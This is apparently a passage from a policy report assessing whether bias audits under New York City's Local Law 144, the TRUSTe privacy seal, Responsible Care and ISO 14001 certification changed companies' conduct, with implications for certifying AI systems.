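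Employers have used this freedom. Of the 26 that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. In NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), Ben Fichter, whose firm carries out these audits, says many employers consider themselves exempt because their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". The law also covers tools that substantially assist a human, so that reason alone doesn't exempt them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

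Some avoidance could be an improvement. An employer that really does give the software's output less weight, and has a person read more applications, has changed its conduct. But applicants can't see how much weight the output gets, and nobody is required to check.

### What the auditors reported

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate the audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list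 the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the problems they met.

Auditors also told the researchers that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Auditors gain business from stricter enforcement, so they have a reason to describe the situation as bad, but they are also among the few people who have seen the unpublished results. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

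An employer with a bad ratio has a financial reason to hide it, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an employer puts the chance of that fine at 1 per cent, the expected cost of hiding the ratio is about $5,500. If publishing adds 2 percentage points to its chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit, the expected cost of publishing is $20,000. A higher chance of getting caught would change this calculation much more than a stricter pass mark would.

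It is hard to estimate how many bad results stay hidden, but employers evidently do publish some unflattering figures. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, which looks suspiciously good, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 per cent of their audits. The samples differ, and the first figure counts ratios while the second counts audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 in each, so the nine low ones could have been spread over most of the reports.

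Companies have also turned the audits into something like a mark, though the law doesn't provide for one. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases".

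### Enforcement before and after the Comptroller's audit

DCWP relied on complaints to find breaches, but applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know an employer has used it. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches that DCWP had missed, whereas DCWP had found one. Nobody has proved these 17 instances in court, so they don't give the share of employers that broke the law, but they suggest that DCWP's reviews were poor. The auditors also tested the city's 311 helpline, and N'dure reports that 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools went wrong.

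The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to his announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP committed to most of the 13 recommendations. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit if employers expected a crackdown.

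WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a bigger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. Automated decision-making is one of his early priorities, and the firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. But no penalty under Local Law 144 appears to be public yet.

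The audit duty also appears unchanged. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees, but doesn't widen the definition or set a pass mark. In Illinois, by contrast, the state's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), so an employer there can't comply just by publishing a poor audit result.

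### Whether anyone changed their tools

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs because of the law, though it still uses them elsewhere. If this is true, the law changed the employer's conduct, but applicants may not have benefited. The people who replaced the software may be more biased than it was, and the employer doesn't have to publish their selection rates.

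By early 2024 Fichter's firm had also completed audits for a few dozen vendors. The law places no duty on vendors, but their customers presumably wanted the results. A vendor that has seen a ratio of 0.6 for Black women has a reason to fix its tool. Wright and colleagues think this is how the law is most likely to work, by making companies measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. I find that plausible, but nobody has published a case in which a vendor found a low ratio, altered its tool and showed that the ratio improved.

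Such cases are hard to identify by comparing successive audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Others used new data, but without version numbers the researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed. If the hotel's ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor might have retrained the software, or the hotel might have had different applicants or joined a larger pool.

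The evidence for avoidance is therefore much stronger than the evidence for repair. Unlike Gujarat's factories, New York's employers have no legal limit to meet, and for the first two years hardly anyone checked whether they had published a figure. Some employers replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the record that could have shown an improvement.

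## Privacy seals and environmental standards: evidence on whether marks change conduct

New York's audits rarely let anyone compare a hiring tool before and after its vendor saw a bad result. Researchers have better data on some older marks. They have tested websites that carry a privacy seal and tracked the emissions of thousands of chemical plants, which provides some evidence on whether holding a mark improves a company's conduct.

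### Selection and treatment

Companies with a mark may behave better than others because better companies are more likely to seek it (a selection effect) or because the mark improves its holders' conduct (a treatment effect). An energy supplier choosing an assistant can benefit from either effect, but a government that wants householders to get better advice needs a treatment effect.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies mixes the two. Suppose researchers test billing assistants like Larkfield's for two imaginary marks, and record how often they give wrong advice:

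| Companies | Year before certification | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of mark A | 3% | 2% | −1 point |
| Companies without mark A | 5% | 4% | −1 point |
| Holders of mark B | 8% | 5% | −3 points |
| Companies without mark B | 4% | 3% | −1 point |

Mark A seems to have achieved nothing. Its holders make half as many mistakes as their competitors after certification, but they were already ahead before it, and both groups improved by one point. Holders of mark B still do worse than their competitors, but they improved by two points more than those competitors did.

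Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the mark. That may not be true of mark B, because a company that applies after an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway.

A lottery would give more reliable evidence. Suppose 200 companies want a certificate, and a government offers to pay for 100 of them, chosen at random. A year later, 60 of the winners are certified, as are 10 of the losers, which paid for their own certificates. The winners' AI assistants give wrong advice 3.5 per cent of the time and the losers' 4 per cent. Winning therefore raised the certification rate by 50 percentage points and lowered the rate of wrong advice by 0.5 points. If winning affected the advice only through certification, then certification cut the rate of wrong advice by about 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 percentage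 point among companies that got certified because they won.

None of the studies of seals and standards below used random assignment. The Gujarat experiment did, but it randomised how factories' auditors were chosen and paid, not which factories held a mark.

### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe, an American organisation, sold a privacy seal that eBay displayed on its registration page. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked the seal against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered and looked for spyware.

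Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of about 528,000 sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. His journal article, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (2011), reports the same pattern. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single sign-up led to 485 emails a week.

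TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. A result that good would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if its members were no better than other sites, so it is encouraging but not conclusive. BBBOnLine's examination was also slow, and it later closed the seal to new applicants.

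Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for some things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending a lot of email. TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme. Most visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe to use. Edelman's figures show that it was a poor guide to that, though they don't show that members broke TRUSTe's rules.

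Edelman's results also don't show that the seal made any site worse, because he measured each site's behaviour only once. To compare members over time, he used old membership lists and assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, against 3.4 per cent of 1,554 members in January 2006. If his assumption is roughly right, TRUSTe built its reputation on good sites and then let worse ones benefit from it.

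In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe over charges that it had deceived consumers. The complaint alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised between 2006 and 2013. A site that TRUSTe didn't recheck could have changed its practices and kept the seal. The complaint also alleged that TRUSTe had let websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000, according to The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014). The FTC approved the final order in March 2015, which prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

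### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal accident in India killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to take part. The programme's codes contained over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

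King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than their peers. They then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

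When the researchers compared each company only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method removes fixed differences between companies, but it can estimate the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined late or left early. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study therefore gives no evidence that Responsible Care helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

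Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period, so many members could truthfully have advertised a large improvement since joining, even if the programme contributed nothing to it.

### ISO 14001

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the environmental standard ISO 14001 certifies a management system and lets the company set its own targets. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of air-pollution rules in 2000 and 2001 by about 25 days a year. Their *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

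The unadjusted gap is much smaller. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year. These averages are doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4 per cent as the average for all facilities, 96 per cent of which were uncertified.

Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the adjustment for selection. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to seek a certificate, and Potoski and Prakash had to estimate how those facilities would have done without one. In place of random assignment, they used each facility's earlier emissions, assuming that these affected later compliance only through the decision to certify. They defend this assumption by arguing that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork, not amounts of pollution. That is reasonable, but a plant with higher emissions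 may also have more equipment to keep in order, and then the assumption fails. The result held when they relaxed the assumption, though it then depended more on the statistical form of their model.

### Why the results differ

Potoski and Prakash conjecture that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 and Responsible Care had different results. ISO strongly encourages such audits for ISO 14001, whereas Responsible Care at first had none. They note that ISO 14001 also seemed to have no way of punishing companies that fell short.

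From 2005 the association required outside certification for Responsible Care, modelled on ISO 14001. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the two studies give little support to the idea that outside audits are enough to change conduct.

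The studies may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. An auditor can easily spot an overdue permit report, and a factory can file it without polluting any less. Filing overdue reports could explain better compliance with the rules, but not the lower emissions in Potoski and Prakash's second paper.

King and Lenox emphasise sanctions. They contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, which could pass its findings to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and once the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power had far fewer companies and less competition, so the comparison makes it plausible that sanctions matter but doesn't prove it.

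Later reviews of ISO 14001 don't settle the matter. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, started with 2,796 papers and found 94 rigorous enough to include. They describe the findings as often contradictory, and complain that the studies use similar methods, which tend to produce "quite predictable and optimistic results". A meta-analysis by Erauskin‐Tolosa, Zubeltzu‐Jaka and colleagues (2020), two of whom also worked on the 2017 review, pooled 53 studies of 182,926 companies and found that ISO 14001 and a similar European scheme had a positive influence on environmental performance.

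Pooling studies reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that the studies share. If well-run companies everywhere are more likely to seek certificates, adding more companies makes the estimate more precise but leaves it just as biased. I think ISO 14001 probably does some good in some places, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

### Whether people trust a label, and whether they should

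TRUSTe advertised a client's report that the seal had increased registrations. *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) quotes the FTC's view that seals are "persuasive to consumers". But according to Edelman's figures, visitors should have trusted a site slightly less when they saw the seal.

A mark is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have been 97.5 per cent confident that a site was trustworthy before noticing the seal and 94.6 per cent confident afterwards.

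For AI, Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, ran an experiment on whom people want as the certifier. They told 404 people in the UK that a certifier would test AI systems against international principles, and randomly varied who the certifier was. The systems made decisions about such things as social housing, medical images and insurance prices. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7:

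| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government's lead over the two lowest-rated options was statistically significant, but its lead over non-governmental organisations was not. Government certification had a clear advantage in health and safety, but not in social or financial decisions.

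The small gap between the last two rows is bad news for certifiers such as UL and AIUC. If consumers see no difference between a third-party certificate and a company's own declaration, a developer that wants only consumers' approval has little reason to pay for the certificate. However, the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about half a point, and Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that some participants didn't understand what a self-declaration was.

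The main experiment had no group without certification, so it can't show how much a label raises trust. It also didn't ask anyone to choose or use a product. An experiment that fixed both problems would still measure only what people believe, and stronger belief can do harm. Suppose Larkfield's assistant gives wrong advice to 50 householders in every 1,000, and half of them, 25 people, act on it without checking. If a badge raises that share to 80 per cent, the number rises to 40, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Larkfield would have to cut its wrong advice from 50 cases to about 31 to bring the number back to 25.

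### What is missing for AI developers

No published study appears to have measured whether certification causes AI developers to change their behaviour. Before-and-after evidence is also scarce, although the Canadian pilot at ATB Financial produced a suggestive result. Studies of New York's Local Law 144 examine compulsory disclosure rather than a certification mark.

ISO/IEC 42001 is still new and few companies are certified to it, but the lack of data is a larger obstacle to studying whether certification changes conduct. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because American plants had to report their emissions whether or not they joined the program. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers file no comparable public record of wrong advice or of agents entering other people's systems.

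Researchers could put the same unpublished questions to the assistants of 100 companies applying for a certificate, then repeat the test a year later, when perhaps half have been certified. If the certifier took the applicants in random order, the companies still waiting would make a fair comparison group. The study would cover only behaviour that the questions can reveal, but it would be much better evidence than certificate holders' own accounts.

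### How a mark could change conduct

Buyers can insist on a mark, as Ford did when it required its suppliers to certify to ISO 14001. In *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, Liston-Heyes and Heyes found that exporting encourages companies to adopt the standard, even after they corrected for substantial publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. This is good evidence that customers can spread certification, but it doesn't show that certified suppliers behave better. DeepDelver's account of the market for SOC 2 reports suggests that some suppliers respond to such demands by looking for the cheapest audit. A buyer who wants better conduct could put a maximum error rate in the contract and test for it.

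Insurance could change conduct more directly if insurers charged careless developers higher premiums. No public claims data show whether AIUC's certificates have reduced losses. Even if certified agents led to fewer claims, selection could be the reason, since careful developers are more likely to apply and insurers prefer to cover them.

The law can also reward certified companies. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes American programmes that offered strong environmental performers fewer inspections, faster permits and lighter penalties. The programmes were meant to encourage weaker companies to copy them, but this description doesn't show whether they did. Potoski and Prakash found that facilities inspected more often were more likely to seek an ISO 14001 certificate, so pressure from regulators may encourage adoption. They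 also found better compliance in states with their own voluntary programmes, but couldn't tell which caused the other.

For AI, it is too early to tell whether the EU's presumption of conformity will change what providers do. Legal protection could make companies less careful. King and Lenox point out that a company facing a claim for environmental damage could cite its membership of Responsible Care as evidence that it had not been negligent. If courts accepted an AI certificate as similar evidence, some developers might do only what the certificate requires.

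Fear of losing a mark should influence its holders if certifiers do withdraw it. TRUSTe reported only two revocations in ten years and had well over 1,000 members for most of that time, so a member's chance of losing the seal was around one in 5,000 a year. If the seal brought in $100,000 of profit annually, that risk cost the member about $20 a year. Most websites would lose far more than that if they stopped selling email addresses.
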